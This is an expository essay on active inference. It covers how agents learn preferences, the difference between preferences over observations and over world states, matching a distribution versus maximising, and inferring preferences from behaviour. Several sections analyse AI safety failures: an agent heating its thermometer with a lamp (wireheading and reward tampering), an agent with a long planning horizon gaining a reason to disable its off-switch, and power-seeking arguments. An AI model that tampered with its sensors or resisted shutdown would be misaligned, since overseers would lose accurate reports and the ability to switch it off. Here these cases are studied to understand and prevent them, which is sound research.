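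The agent's calculations involved no reward, but someone had to choose the parking place and arrange the controlled environment so that the car got there. The agent would have learned to expect the bottom of the valley just as readily if its training had ended there. Junker and colleagues count the study among those that assume a beneficial environment. This assumption is doubtful for animals, including humans, since a child who grows up hungry could learn to expect hunger. The agent must also stop learning from its observations at the right time. If it kept revising its expectations after its release, a few failed climbs might teach it to expect to stay at the bottom.

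Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, put the lesson into a preference distribution. They point out that modellers often use the final goal as the preferred outcome at every step. For the mountain car, such a preference is little help with the early moves unless the agent can plan all the way to the top. Their agent instead learns from an expert's demonstrations what to prefer next, given what it observes now. At the bottom of the valley, it could learn to prefer being a little further back. Its reward for each step is

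log preference for the next observation + information gained about the hidden state

With this reward, expected free energy works like a value function with its sign reversed, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can train the agent. Shin and colleagues report results comparable to those of traditional methods for inferring a reward from behaviour.

Demonstrations let an agent prefer outcomes it has never reached itself, which it can't learn from counts of its own outcomes. But an expert's most frequent outcomes aren't always the ones the expert wants. Suppose a commuter waits 20 minutes for a bus every morning, and a learner records what follows each minute at the stop. Another minute of waiting follows 95% of the time and a bus 5% of the time. The log preference is −0.05 for more waiting and −3 for the bus, so on preference alone the learner would rather keep waiting than take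 the bus. The learner can't tell why the commuter waits without knowing where they are going.

### Habit, and wanting what one has never had

The same confusion arises when an agent learns its preferences by counting its own experiences. Someone who has taken a crowded train every weekday for ten years has a very large count for crowded trains, but would still be delighted to get a lift. The theory already has a better way to represent this repetition, as a habit. *Active inference and learning* treats habits as something an agent learns from its own goal-directed behaviour, a mapping from each state to the next that ignores context and time. Such a habit can explain why the commuter sets off for the station on a day off without implying that they like the train. If the preferences in C also grow by counting, the theory can no longer distinguish a habit from a desire.

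Counting explains some preferences, since people do grow fond of familiar songs and home towns. It works much less well for things a person has never had. Suppose a woman who lives far inland can choose among ten kinds of outing, one of them a trip to the sea, each with a starting count of 1. At first C gives the sea 10%. After 990 outings of the other nine kinds, it gives the sea 0.1%. By this rule, she should want to see the sea less with every year inland, but people often long more for something the longer they go without it. The rule also wrongly implies that someone who has eaten little for a month should want a full stomach less, because they have few recent experiences of one to count. Grimbly and colleagues' rule correctly raises the score for food as the reserve falls.

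Curiosity alone doesn't explain why the woman dreams of the sea and not of a sewage works. If she has never seen either, she has as much to learn about the sewage works as about the sea.

A defender can combine selection with counting by letting evolution set the starting counts. Suppose people are born with a count of 90 for sweet drinks and 10 for bitter ones. After 100 cups of black coffee, the counts are 90 and 110, so a strong preference for sweet drinks has become a slight preference for bitter ones. If the starting counts were 900 and 100, sweet drinks would still have 82% of the total after the same coffee. Evolution could therefore set both what a newborn prefers and how strongly that preference resists change. However, setting the resistance brings back Klein's dilemma about predictions that must both resist evidence and respond to it.

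Learning preferences by counting past experiences explains acquired tastes, but it also implies that a patient who has had hundreds of migraines should have come to like them. The modeller could fix this by counting only pleasant experiences, or by subtracting from the count after unpleasant ones. But then pleasantness rather than frequency determines what the agent comes to prefer, and it plays the same role as reward in reinforcement learning.

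A better reply is that an agent can have preferences for general features rather than particular outcomes. C might encode the woman's preferences for open space, quiet and beauty without any preference for the sea itself. Her model, built from photographs and friends' stories, predicts that the sea would offer all three. This explains many desires for new things, such as wanting to try a fruit because a friend says it is sweet.

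In 2012, Friston and colleagues described a hierarchy in which each level constrains the one below it and changes more slowly, with natural selection as the slowest level. A desire for a particular beach could therefore come and go while the general preferences behind it hardly change.

The origin of the general preferences still needs explaining. If people learned them by counting, the migraine problem would apply to them too, and a child raised without company would not miss it. If natural selection fixed them, a modest list of inherited preferences has to account for everything people ultimately want. That list can easily include water, warmth, sex and company, but it is harder to say which inherited preferences would lead someone to spend ten years on a mathematical proof. The simulations so far have used only the simplest preferences, such as those for food, water and friendly company.

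## Preferences over observations and preferences over states of the world

Someone who turns up the heating until the thermometer reads 20°C wants a warm room and cares about the reading only as a sign of one. In most of the models described so far, the preference distribution C covers observations, so it would describe someone who wants the reading itself. A modeller can instead define preferences over hidden states, such as the warmth of the room. The two kinds of preference usually favour the same plans, but they may conflict if an agent can interfere with its own sensors.

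### Two forms of risk

Let C<sub>o</sub> be the agent's preference distribution over observations and C<sub>s</sub> its preference distribution over states. The risk of a plan π then has two forms:

Risk over observations = D<sub>KL</sub>[Q(o | π) ‖ C<sub>o</sub>(o)]

Risk over states = D<sub>KL</sub>[Q(s | π) ‖ C<sub>s</sub>(s)]

The ambiguity term is the same whether preferences are over observations or states, and the choice between them often depends on practical considerations. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) recommends risk over observations when the generative model is unknown, or when only preferences about outcomes can be quantified. According to *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, a snapshot of the desired situation is enough to specify a preference over observations. But agents have trouble matching observations as detailed as camera images, so designers of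 artificial agents have rarely used this method. To use preferences over states, the designer has to know the model and the agent's preferred states in advance, or infer those states from preferred observations.

Suppose an agent is in charge of a cold room and has two plans. Turning on the heating warms the room to 20°C 80% of the time. Pointing a lamp at the thermometer leaves the room cold but produces a reading of 20°C 99% of the time. Without the lamp the thermometer is accurate, and the agent knows all of this. If C<sub>o</sub> gives 0.95 to a reading of 20°C and 0.05 to any other reading, the expected cost of each plan (minus its expected log preference) is

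Heating: −(0.8 × log 0.95 + 0.2 × log 0.05) ≈ 0.64

Lamp: −(0.99 × log 0.95 + 0.01 × log 0.05) ≈ 0.08

If we ignore information gain, the agent warms the thermometer. If C<sub>s</sub> instead gives 0.95 to a warm room and 0.05 to a cold one, the lamp's penalty is −log 0.05, or about 3.0, because the room is certain to stay cold. The penalty for heating is still 0.64, so the agent heats the room.

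One equation connects the two forms of risk:

Risk over states = risk over observations + E<sub>Q(o | π)</sub>[D<sub>KL</sub>[Q(s | o, π) ‖ C(s | o)]]

Here Q(s | o, π) is what the agent will believe about the state after following the plan and seeing the observation. C(s | o) is what someone would believe after the same observation if they used the agent's preferences over states as their prior. The extra term can't be negative, so risk over states is always at least as large as risk over observations.

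*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* and *Sophisticated Inference* both replace preferences over states with preferences over observations by assuming that the extra term is small. They describe this term as the divergence between the predicted and the true posterior, which makes it sound like an error a competent agent would avoid. But C(s | o) depends on what the agent wants, so the term can be large even when the agent's inferences are perfect. After using the lamp, the agent sees 20°C and correctly infers that the room is cold. Under C(s | o), which treats the agent's preferences as expectations, the same reading implies that the room is warm.

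If we split the 0.05 for a cold room into 0.04 for an ordinary cold room and 0.01 for a cold room with a lamp on the thermometer, the preferences imply a probability of about 0.96 for a reading of 20°C.

| Plan | Risk over states | Risk over observations | Extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the heating | 0.184 | 0.176 | 0.009 |
| Point the lamp at the thermometer | 4.605 | 0.017 | 4.588 |

The approximation is very accurate for heating but fails completely for the lamp. A modeller who tested it only on ordinary plans would not discover this failure.

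The two forms agree exactly when each state produces its own distinct observation with certainty, because the observation then identifies the state. Champion and colleagues note that Friston and others reached a similar result for physical systems with almost no random fluctuations, in which little information is lost between states and observations. The lamp breaks this condition because a warm room and a heated thermometer give the same reading.

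### Preferences that no state of the world could satisfy

Champion and colleagues also proved that the connection between the two forms limits which observations an agent can prefer. The connection requires the preferred world to have the same A matrix as the actual one, so that an agent that prefers warm rooms also prefers whatever readings warm rooms produce. The preferred probability of a reading is then its probability in each state, weighted by the preference for that state:

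C<sub>o</sub> = A C<sub>s</sub>

Their example has two states and two observations, and we can read it as a very poor thermometer:

| Reading | Warm room | Cold room |
|---|---|---|
| "Warm" | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "Cold" | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Suppose the agent wants to see "warm" 80% of the time, and let *x* be the preferred probability of a warm room that would produce this. Then 0.6*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*) = 0.8, which gives *x* = 2 for a warm room and −1 for a cold one, and neither is a valid probability. A room that was always warm would produce a "warm" reading only 60% of the time, and one that was always cold would do so 40% of the time, so the model allows only preferences for "warm" readings between 40% and 60%.

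C<sub>o</sub> has to be a weighted average of the columns of A. If there are as many observations as states, every C<sub>o</sub> is possible only when each state produces its own observation with certainty. Otherwise some preferences over observations are ruled out, even with fairly good sensors. With a thermometer that is right nine times in ten, a 95% preference for a reading of 20°C is impossible because it would require a preference of about 106% for a warm room.

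Champion and colleagues say that the problem is with the derivations and that working agents clearly exist. An agent with the "impossible" 80% preference can still use risk over observations. A warm room would have a risk of 0.10 and a cold room 0.38, with equal ambiguity, so the agent would sensibly choose the warm room. But it can't translate its goal into a preference over states. An agent with both kinds of preference could have goals that no world would satisfy.

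They also ask whether preferences learned by counting observations are compatible with the model. Such preferences should be compatible in the long run if the agent's A matrix is accurate. The observations the agent counts come from the states it visits, so their frequencies approach a weighted average of the columns of A. The initial counts could still put the preferences outside the permitted range for a while.

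When there are more states than observations, a preference over readings can be compatible with more than one preference over states. Suppose the accurate thermometer can also be warmed by a lamp that always makes it read 20°C. A 95% preference for a reading of 20°C is then compatible with a 95% preference for a warm room, but also with a 95% preference for a cold room with the lamp on the thermometer. C<sub>o</sub> doesn't indicate which one the modeller had in mind.

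### Wireheading

Using the lamp is a simple case of *wireheading*, which *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines as manipulating the measurement of reward rather than pursuing what the reward was meant to encourage. The term comes from experiments published by James Olds and Peter Milner in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres kept stimulating themselves instead of seeking food. According to the 2025 paper, wireheading has been studied widely in theory but rarely demonstrated empirically. The theoretical work usually considers agents that maximise reward, but the same arguments apply to active inference, which treats a reward as one more preferred observation.

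In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a *delusion box*, a device between an agent and its environment that the agent can program to change its own inputs. They compared four idealised agents that differ only in what they value and how far ahead they look.

| Agent | What it seeks | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The highest reward | Sets its reward signal to the maximum |
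| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching its goal | Produces the shortest sequence of such observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Evidence that rules out hypotheses about its environment | Doesn't use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't have to be sure that the box exists. If it could get an average reward of *r* without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will use the box if it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − *r*). For an *r* of 0.5, that is two thirds. This agent can fake its reward and still see everything else, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau presented arguments for these results rather than full proofs.

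An active inference agent with preferences over observations resembles the goal-seeking agent in its expected log preference and the knowledge-seeking agent in its information gain. An agent that only reduced prediction error would be closest to the prediction-seeking agent and would use the box to create its own dark room.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. In its example of input tampering, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination and stops driving. The lamp is also a case of input tampering, since the agent changes the reading and leaves C<sub>o</sub> alone.

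One remedy they consider is to make the reward depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. Pointing the lamp at the thermometer and then seeing 20°C could then score badly, even though 20°C is the preferred reading. They show that such a reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But the reward function in their proof just rewards the agent for following that policy, and it would usually be easier to program the policy directly. The 2012 method of writing the best policy's moves into an agent's prior had the same drawback.

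### Whether curiosity protects the agent

An agent that wants to learn about the room has a reason to leave the thermometer alone. In the heating example, an unaltered reading shows whether the heating worked, an information gain of 0.50. A reading altered by the lamp gives no information about the room. The table shows the expected free energy, which is the expected cost minus the information gain, for different reliabilities of the heating and strengths of preference.

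| Plan | Preference for 20°C | Expected cost | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating, works 80% of the time | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Heating, works 85% of the time | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Lamp | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Heating, works 85% of the time | 0.999 | 1.04 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Lamp | 0.999 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |

Information gain narrows the lamp's lead, and heating wins by a small margin if it works 85% of the time. With a stronger preference, the lamp wins again. A reading with two possible values can add at most log 2, or 0.69, but a strong preference can penalise a failure by any amount, so curiosity protects the agent less as its preference gets stronger.

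Everitt and colleagues reach a related conclusion about reward. If the agent and its reward function share observations, tampering deprives the agent of information it may need, which somewhat weakens its incentive to tamper. This deterrent disappears if they use different sensors. An agent that could feel the cold air directly could put a lamp on the thermometer to get its preferred reading and still know the temperature.

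The ambiguity term does not have the same protective effect and, on its own, can encourage tampering. A stuck thermometer has no ambiguity because its reading never varies. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* describes low-ambiguity outcomes as informative and gives the example of switching on a light in the dark. But when the lamp is on the thermometer, the reading is highly predictable and gives no information about the room.

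Suppose the thermometer is right nine times in ten, and the agent has preferences about the state of the room but none about the lamp. The ambiguity is 0.33 in normal use and 0.06 with the lamp on the thermometer. If the agent scores plans by risk over states plus ambiguity, heating the room and also using the lamp scores 0.27 better than heating the room alone, so the agent would warm the room but lose its means of checking the temperature.

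Champion and colleagues' analysis explains how this can happen. In general, only when the risk is over observations is risk plus ambiguity equivalent to the form that rewards information gain. With risk over states, the score penalises noisy sensors without rewarding informative ones. However, they find that only the version with states has a derivation, which assumes that the agent will reach its preferred distribution at some future time. The version that explicitly rewards information is justified by its intuitive appeal.

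### Judging the world by one's own beliefs

Preferences over states resemble a proposal from the literature on wireheading. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard suggested defining an agent's utility in terms of a model of the environment that it learns from its observations and actions, so that it would have no reason to delude itself. Everitt and colleagues call such schemes belief-based rewards. An agent of this kind rejects the lamp if it knows what the lamp does, but it can only compare C<sub>s</sub> with its inference about the room, not with the room itself.

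Suppose the agent's model contains two states, a warm room and a cold one, and a fixed A matrix in which a reading of 20°C means that the room is warm. It has no state for a cold room with a heated thermometer. When the agent first points the lamp at the thermometer, it sees 20°C, infers that the room is warm and updates its B matrix to make it more probable that the lamp warms the room. After many trials, it predicts that using the lamp will lead to a warm room 99% of the time. The expected cost of using the lamp is then 0.08, the same as for the agent that wanted the reading. Because of the error in its model, the agent that prefers a warm room evaluates the lamp as if it preferred a warm reading.

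This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to deceive itself. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* makes the broader point that an inaccurate model causes failures much simpler than wireheading, such as someone mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair.

An agent can correct its model if it gets better evidence. Everitt and colleagues argue that belief-based rewards prevent this kind of tampering only if observations sometimes reveal whether the agent has done the task, and if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. In one of their simulated worlds, an agent has to push diamonds into a goal area and can add fake diamonds to what it sees. Belief-based rewards work there because the agent starts with accurate observations and can later clear the fakes from its view. An agent whose only evidence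 about a room had always come from a heated thermometer could not learn that the reading differs from the room's temperature.

A plan can also corrupt the agent's inference directly. For example, a drug might make people believe their room is warm when it isn't. If the agent scores the drug by its present forecast of the room, the penalty is 3.0, because the room will be cold. If it scores the drug by what it will later believe, the penalty is close to 0.05. The two scores normally agree, because an agent that updates correctly can't expect new evidence to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. They differ only when a plan interferes with the updating. The standard formula uses the present forecast, so an agent with an accurate model would refuse the drug. The agents described earlier that take pleasure in their own beliefs would have a reason to take it. An agent that took the drug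 by accident would see no need to turn on the heating afterwards.

Preferences over states also depend on how the agent's model represents those states. According to *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, hidden states may or may not exist in the external world, and an agent that is still learning may reorganise them. Everitt and colleagues describe two models that represent the same belief in opposite ways, so 90% confidence in one state is (0.9, 0.1) in the first model and (0.1, 0.9) in the second. If an agent switched from one model to the other and kept the same C<sub>s</sub>, it would try to cool the room.

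An agent that foresaw such a change might try to prevent it by protecting its current model, even from improvements. Everitt and colleagues show that designing the agent to plan as if its future actions will follow from its current model removes this incentive. However, someone still has to update C<sub>s</sub> when the model changes.

Preferences over observations avoid this particular problem, because a reading of 20°C stays the same however the agent reorganises its model. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* therefore recommends them while the set of states is still changing. Champion and colleagues consider preferences over states safer because they are always compatible with the model. But they point out that when a neural network learns the states, these may be too hard to interpret for anyone to tell which one is the warm room.

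## Matching a preference distribution versus maximising reward

Someone who only wants to maximise their chance of success will always choose a 99% chance over a 90% chance if the plans are otherwise equal. An agent whose preference distribution C gives success a probability of 0.9 might keep the 90% plan, because it already matches what the agent prefers. Sajid and colleagues describe a reward maximiser as trying to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, and an agent that matches a distribution as dividing its time among states in proportion to its preferences. Some advocates of active inference have likened matching a distribution to settling for what is good enough, but the comparison holds only under certain models and is misleading even there.

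### Settling for good enough

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word *satisficing* for choosing without looking for the best option. A satisficer sets a standard, considers options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. For example, someone sending an urgent parcel might choose the first courier they find with an on-time rate of at least 85%. This saves effort, so satisficing is part of the study of *bounded rationality*, the behaviour of agents with limited time and computing power.

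A *bounded objective* limits how much an agent can gain, but the agent may still try to get as close to that limit as it can. If an on-time parcel is worth 1 and a late one 0, a maximiser will still choose a courier with a 99% on-time rate over one with 90%, and one with 99.9% over both. Randomised choice is also different from accepting any option that meets a standard. The diner in the earlier lunch example sometimes ate at the canteen only because a softmax made the choice partly random.

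An active inference agent that scores every plan against the preference distribution C does at least as much calculation as an agent that compares expected rewards, although *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents the idea of agents as active predictors as a way to deal with limited computing power. A matching agent can also reject a plan for being too reliable, which no satisficer does.

### One choice, two models

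Suppose three couriers charge the same price and deliver 70%, 90% and 99% of parcels on time. The customer's preference distribution C gives probability 0.9 to an on-time parcel and 0.1 to a late one. As in the earlier examples, the customer scores each courier by expected free energy, which is the negative expected log preference minus the information gain (the mutual information between states and observations).

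If *p* is the courier's on-time rate, the first term, labelled "expected cost" in the table, is −*p* log 0.9 − (1 − *p*) log 0.1. The second term depends on what the modeller treats as the hidden state.

In one model, the hidden state is whether the parcel arrives on time. The courier's reliability goes into the B matrix, which predicts states, and the customer knows the state with certainty once she sees the parcel. The information gain then equals her entire uncertainty about the delivery, −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

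In the other model, the hidden state is which courier has the parcel, and the customer already knows that. The courier's reliability goes into the A matrix as noise in what she observes, as did the 0.9 chance of reward in the correct arm in the maze example. She learns nothing new about the state from a late parcel, so the information gain is zero.

| On-time rate | Expected cost | Information gain if the chance is in the state | Score if the chance is in the state | Score if the chance is in the observation |
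|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Lower scores are better, so the customer chooses the 90% courier under the first model and the 99% courier under the second. The risk terms for the three couriers are 0.15, 0 and 0.07 in both models. The second model adds ambiguity terms of 0.61, 0.33 and 0.06, and the 99% courier's lower ambiguity outweighs its penalty for being more reliable than C specifies.

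The first model scores best when *p* is exactly 0.9. As *p* rises, the expected cost falls at a constant rate of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Above one half, the information gain also falls, at a rate of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which reaches 2.2 when *p* is 0.9. Beyond that point, the information gain falls faster than the expected cost. A courier who was never late would score 0.105, worse than the 0.044 scored by one who was late a fifth of the time.

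The couriers and the customer's wishes are the same in both models, so her apparent modesty comes from where the modeller put the chance of a delay. The 0.9 measures how strongly she prefers punctual parcels in the second model, but it works as a target frequency in the first, which might not be what the modeller intended if they only meant to express a strong preference.

Expected utility theory can't reproduce the first model's ranking, whatever utilities it assigns to "on time" and "late", because it requires the value of a chance of success to rise or fall steadily as the chance grows. One defence of the theory, which *Math for AI safety* describes, is that an agent with circular preferences will pay to make trades that return it to where it started, but poorer. The matching agent avoids this because it ranks all plans by a single score, but it would exchange a ticket with a 99% chance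 of a prize for one with a 90% chance.

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control*, distinguish maximising expected log preference from minimising the divergence between predicted outcomes and the preference distribution C. They simulated an agent whose preferences had two peaks, at 1 and 4. Maximising expected log preference produced a very narrow forecast at the single most preferred value, while minimising the divergence reproduced both peaks almost exactly.

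Millidge and colleagues also suggest that minimising divergence explains *probability matching*, in which people who could always choose an option that wins 90% of the time choose one that wins 10% of the time on about a tenth of trials. Whether it does depends on what C describes. If the person prefers to win 90% of the time, always choosing the better option matches that preference exactly, whereas probability matching wins only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). To get probability matching, the modeller has to give the person a preference for choosing the options in those proportions, which is close to assuming the result. Millidge and colleagues accept that the behaviour gets less reward in simple, stable tasks, and suggest that the extra exploration might make up for it in changing ones.

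### When matching becomes maximising

Adding a fourth courier, who is on time 99.9% of the time, shows what happens as C concentrates on one outcome. The scores are for the first model, where the randomness is in the state.

| C for "on time" | 70% courier | 90% courier | 99% courier | 99.9% courier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.154 | 0 | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| 0.99 | 0.778 | 0.144 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 0.999 | 1.462 | 0.367 | 0.014 | 0 |

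An agent that matches a preference distribution passes up a higher chance of success only when the goal is easy enough for some available plan to exceed its target probability. Below the target, every increase in the chance of success improves the agent's score. If C gives success a probability of 0.9 but the best plan succeeds only 40% of the time, the agent chooses that plan, as a reward maximiser would.

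As C approaches certainty in one outcome, the penalty for failure grows larger than any possible information gain, as in the heated thermometer example. Matching C then becomes maximising the chance of that outcome.

In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa and colleagues prove a more general version. They build C from a reward function with the softmax described earlier and let the inverse temperature β go to infinity, the *zero-temperature limit*. Apart from a constant, and with no ambiguity, minimising expected free energy then means maximising

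β × expected reward + entropy of future states

The entropy can't exceed a fixed maximum, so for large enough β the agent picks an action sequence with the highest expected reward, and among equally good ones it picks the one with the most varied future states. When the agent can't observe states directly, this result also requires exact inference, and the agent breaks ties in favour of sequences that combine varied states with informative observations.

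This result concerns fixed sequences of actions. A stricter criterion, *Bellman optimality*, requires the best action in every state at every time. Da Costa and colleagues prove that the standard scheme meets this criterion when it plans one step ahead, but not in general when it plans further.

An agent must choose between two doors. The first leads at random to a red room or a blue one. The prize is in the left drawer of the red room and the right drawer of the blue room. The second door leads to a box that contains the prize 60% of the time. The standard scheme evaluates fixed sequences of actions. "First door, left drawer" and "first door, right drawer" each win half the time, so it takes the second door. But an agent that took the first door could see the room's colour, open the correct drawer and win every time.

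The recursive scheme, known as *sophisticated inference*, works backwards from the last step and scores each action assuming the agent will choose well afterwards. In the zero-temperature limit it is Bellman optimal for any finite horizon, provided the agent knows the transition probabilities and infers states exactly. Da Costa and colleagues point out that practical versions usually approximate the inference, so they may not be optimal.

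An agent that takes the second door gets less than it could because it plans badly, which is a separate problem from aiming at 90%. Neither problem is inherent to active inference, since a modeller can fix the planning by using the recursive scheme and the target by sharpening C. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* compares soft and hard preferences in simulation.

### Whether matching makes an agent safer

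In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa and colleagues call active inference "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making", partly because they think it makes agents averse to risk. Their example is a maze where one upper arm pays $1,000 per step, the other loses $1,000 per step, and a cue at the bottom shows which is which. The agent has two moves. An agent that maximises expected reward plus information gain is indifferent between the cue and the arms, so it picks one at random and ends with $2,000, $1,000 or nothing, with equal probability. According to the paper, the active inference agent visits the cue first and ends with $1,000 for certain.

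The formula doesn't support this difference. The paper sets the log preference for each state equal to its reward, up to a constant, so an even chance of gaining or losing $1,000 has the same expected log preference as visiting the cue. Visiting an arm is also as informative as visiting the cue, because either reveals where the reward is. Their expected free energies are therefore equal, and the active inference agent should be indifferent too.

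When the formula does distinguish a gamble from a sure thing, it can favour the gamble. An agent with these preferences, choosing between a certain $0 and a coin toss for plus or minus $1,000, would score the toss 0.69 better because the toss has two possible results to learn about. A steeper penalty for losses would make the agent cautious, but it would also make a reward maximiser cautious. Da Costa and colleagues accept that two small changes, a $1 penalty for staying in the middle and a loss of $1,001 in the bad arm, would make the reward maximiser visit the cue. They object that tuning rewards by hand is impractical in complex environments, though someone also has to choose the numbers in C.

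A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed as a milder alternative to a maximiser, limits the agent in a different way. It starts from a *base distribution* over actions that someone trusts, such as the choices people ordinarily make. It ranks actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q* of the base distribution, and picks at random from what is left in proportion to the base probabilities. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a definition in which an action above the cut-off has a probability of

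base probability / *q*

and actions exactly at the cut-off share whatever probability remains.

Suppose 40% of customers use the 70% courier, 50% use the 90% courier and almost all the rest use the 99% courier. One customer in a million steals a van and delivers the parcel herself, which works 99.9% of the time. A maximiser steals the van. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.2 uses the 90% and 99% couriers about half the time each, and steals the van with probability 5 in a million.

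A matching agent with C at 0.9 doesn't steal the van in this case, but only because an ordinary courier happens to match its target. If that courier went out of business and the van had a 90% success rate, the agent would steal the van, since the van's score of 0 would be better than the 99% courier's 0.07. C describes outcomes and includes nothing about which actions are normal.

Active inference has something like a base distribution in E, the part of the model that holds habits. The agent's probability for a plan is proportional to E(π) × exp(−γG(π)), so an unusual plan starts with a low weight. But this protection weakens as preferences sharpen. With C at 0.9 and a precision γ of 1, the scores of the four options differ by at most 0.15, so the van's probability can be at most 1.2 times its probability under habit. With C at 0.999 and γ at 10, that limit rises to more than two million.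 A quantilizer keeps the limit at 1/*q* however strong its preferences are.

Quantilizers also have problems. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares one to someone who picks at random from a large heap of apples containing a single rotten one. The person needn't trust any particular apple but must trust the heap as a whole, and the paper asks where a trusted distribution would come from. The guarantee also weakens with repetition. With *q* at 0.2, the limit for a sequence of ten separate choices is 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly ten million.

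Any method that makes an agent optimise less also reduces its performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that limiting optimisation will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile as a safety measure. For example, the customer with C at 0.9 accepts ten times as many late parcels as she needs to.

An agent that doesn't maximise reward may still seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the example of Pac-Man, where going left means immediate death and going right leads to a cherry or an apple. For any set of utilities that makes death the best outcome, swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's gives two sets that make survival best. The same count works for any *retargetable* decision rule, roughly one whose choice can be redirected from death to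 the fruit by rearranging its settings. C is such a setting. If an agent's preferences for the three outcomes are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in some order, it survives in four of the six orders. However, the argument only counts possible preferences, and designers don't choose preferences at random.

Some researchers connect matching with power more directly. Da Costa and colleagues say that preferring varied future states keeps an agent's options open, and *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) calls it a kind of *empowerment*, meaning how much an agent's actions influence its future. But the entropy in the formula is the uncertainty that remains after the agent has fixed its actions, so it measures what the agent doesn't control. The entropy term would therefore favour a coach passenger with few options and an unknown destination over a driver with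 a full tank, many options and a settled plan.

### Staying matched over time

Da Costa and colleagues describe active inference as reaching and remaining at a target distribution. If a customer orders medicine every week, C gives on-time delivery a probability of 0.9, and the randomness is in the state, then matching C means using the courier that is on time 90% of the time every week and expecting about five late deliveries a year. The courier that is on time 99% of the time would be late about once every two years for the same price.

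If the 99% courier were the only one available, she could still match her preferences by throwing away one parcel in eleven at random, since 0.99 × 10/11 = 0.9. This would improve her score from 0.07 to 0, whereas a satisficer would keep all the medicine.

The target can also make an agent protect itself. Suppose there is a 1% chance at each step that someone will switch the agent off, permanently putting its goal out of reach. A common simplification of the standard scheme forecasts the chance of the goal at each future step and scores the steps separately. For the first ten steps, the agent has at least a 90% chance of still being on, so it can match C. By step 100 that chance has fallen to 37%, and the step scores at least 0.83. Later steps approach a score of 2.3 each. An agent that plans ten steps ahead would therefore have no reason to interfere with the switch, but one that plans a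 thousand steps ahead would have a strong reason to disable it.

The recursive scheme gives the agent a reason sooner, because it includes the score of whatever situation the agent ends up in. With a hundred steps to go, being off would carry a penalty of 2.3 per step, so a single 1% chance of being switched off adds an expected penalty of about 2.3. That is far more than the difference between any two couriers when C is 0.9.

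In this example, the short planning horizon does more than the modest target to keep the agent from interfering. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a similar measure, which is to train AI systems without using any outcomes beyond a fixed time limit. According to the paper, this should preserve their performance over shorter periods.

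## Inferring preferences from behaviour

A customer who always uses the courier with the 90% on-time rate might be matching her preference distribution, or she might wrongly believe that no other courier is better. An observer sees the choice but not the beliefs and preferences behind it, so researchers who study real people have to infer them from behaviour. When researchers use these estimates to describe a patient, they call it *computational phenotyping*.

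### Fitting a model to choices

Philipp Schwartenbeck and Friston show how to infer preferences from behaviour in *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* (2016), using the maze with two arms and a cue. The subject uses a model of the maze to infer where the reward is. The researcher uses a model of the subject, which includes her model of the maze, to infer what she believes and wants. Schwartenbeck and Friston use the A and B matrices to describe the task, so subjects differ only in their preferences (C) and in how precisely they choose.

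The first step was to simulate a subject with a log preference of 4 for finding a reward, −4 for an empty arm and 0 for everything else. These preferences made each reward about 55 times as probable under C as a neutral outcome. The subject's precision could change during a trial as it gained or lost confidence in its plans. The parameter β set the precision expected at the start, which was 1. The subject ran the maze 128 times, with the reward on a random side each time and no learning or habits.

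Next, they treated β and the strength of her preferences as unknown. Their software gives the model the observations the subject received, calculates how probable the model makes each choice she made, and adjusts the two unknowns to best explain all her choices. A prior on each unknown also pulls the estimates towards default values. The search settled after 13 rounds, and the estimates had shifted towards those defaults.

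These priors are quite strong, although Schwartenbeck and Friston describe them as fairly uninformative. Each is a normal distribution over the logarithm of a scaling factor, with a variance of 1/16. About two thirds of its probability lies between 0.78 and 1.28 times the default value, and a patient whose preferences were twice as strong as the default would be 2.8 standard deviations from the mean. Estimating such a patient's preferences accurately would take a lot of data.

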